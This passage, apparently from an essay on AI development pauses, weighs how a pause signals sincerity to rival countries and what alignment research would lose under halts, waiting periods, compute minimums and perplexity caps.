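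The rival in the earlier calculation began with a 30 percent suspicion of deceit and needed evidence 3.9 times as likely from a sincere programme as from a cover. A sincere government might have an 80 percent chance of agreeing to delay a training run, and a deceptive one a 60 percent chance. The delay would then reduce the rival's suspicion only to about 24 percent. If a longer pause also stopped small capability experiments, the chance of a deceptive government agreeing might fall to 20 percent. Agreement would then reduce the rival's suspicion to just under 10 percent, which is low enough to meet its requirement. These invented probabilities show why the more demanding pause is the better signal, but that pause also requires a line between safety and capability research.

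The length of the pause also matters. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up after an American pause of around six months. A country that paused for that long would risk its whole lead, so it would be hard to dismiss the pause as insincere. Irving's company could reduce the risk by resuming if its competitors did not pause, but a suspicious rival might then expect the pause to be brief and wait for it to end.

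Irving also questions the common idea that companies would more readily promise to pause if others did. To keep such a promise, they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their competitors, which companies seldom do. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic called in June for a way for developers and governments to slow or pause together. Making that call required little of the company, so it was weaker evidence of sincerity than the later delay. But without a joint arrangement, a company that does pause may have no reliable way to learn whether its competitors have responded.

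### What safety research would lose

Belrose's 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* warned that alignment research might not flourish if capability research stopped. Amodei partly agrees about the AI of that time, comparing a pause then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks researchers can learn an almost endless amount from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

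This is a good reply to Belrose for a short slowdown, but it is less convincing for a halt lasting decades. Researchers could use existing models to study deception, jailbreaks and much of interpretability for years, but some problems may appear only in systems smarter than any they were allowed to build. A halt would also block any alignment methods that reviewers classed as dangerous research.

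If a company chose to pause frontier training, its alignment work would probably benefit at first, because experienced staff and the chips meant for the next frontier model could move to it. But its alignment researchers would lose the chance to study that model. A waiting period would barely disrupt their work if it exempted them. Without an exemption, they could lose access to a new model for up to 90 days, just when they knew least about its flaws.

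Minimum shares would give safety researchers more compute, but perhaps more than they could use well. If a laboratory had good safety projects for only 10 percent of its chips and a law required 30 percent, its managers would have to find a use for the other 20 percent. They might choose projects that also improved the product, which would increase the spillover into capabilities even if nobody lied.

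Under a perplexity cap, researchers could still use current models for the work needed to reach the monitoring milestone, but they could not study models with better pretraining. This restriction matters most for scalable oversight. Researchers could use a weak model to supervise a stronger existing one, as in the weak-to-strong experiments, but they would not know whether their methods worked beyond the cap until after the developers agreed to raise it.
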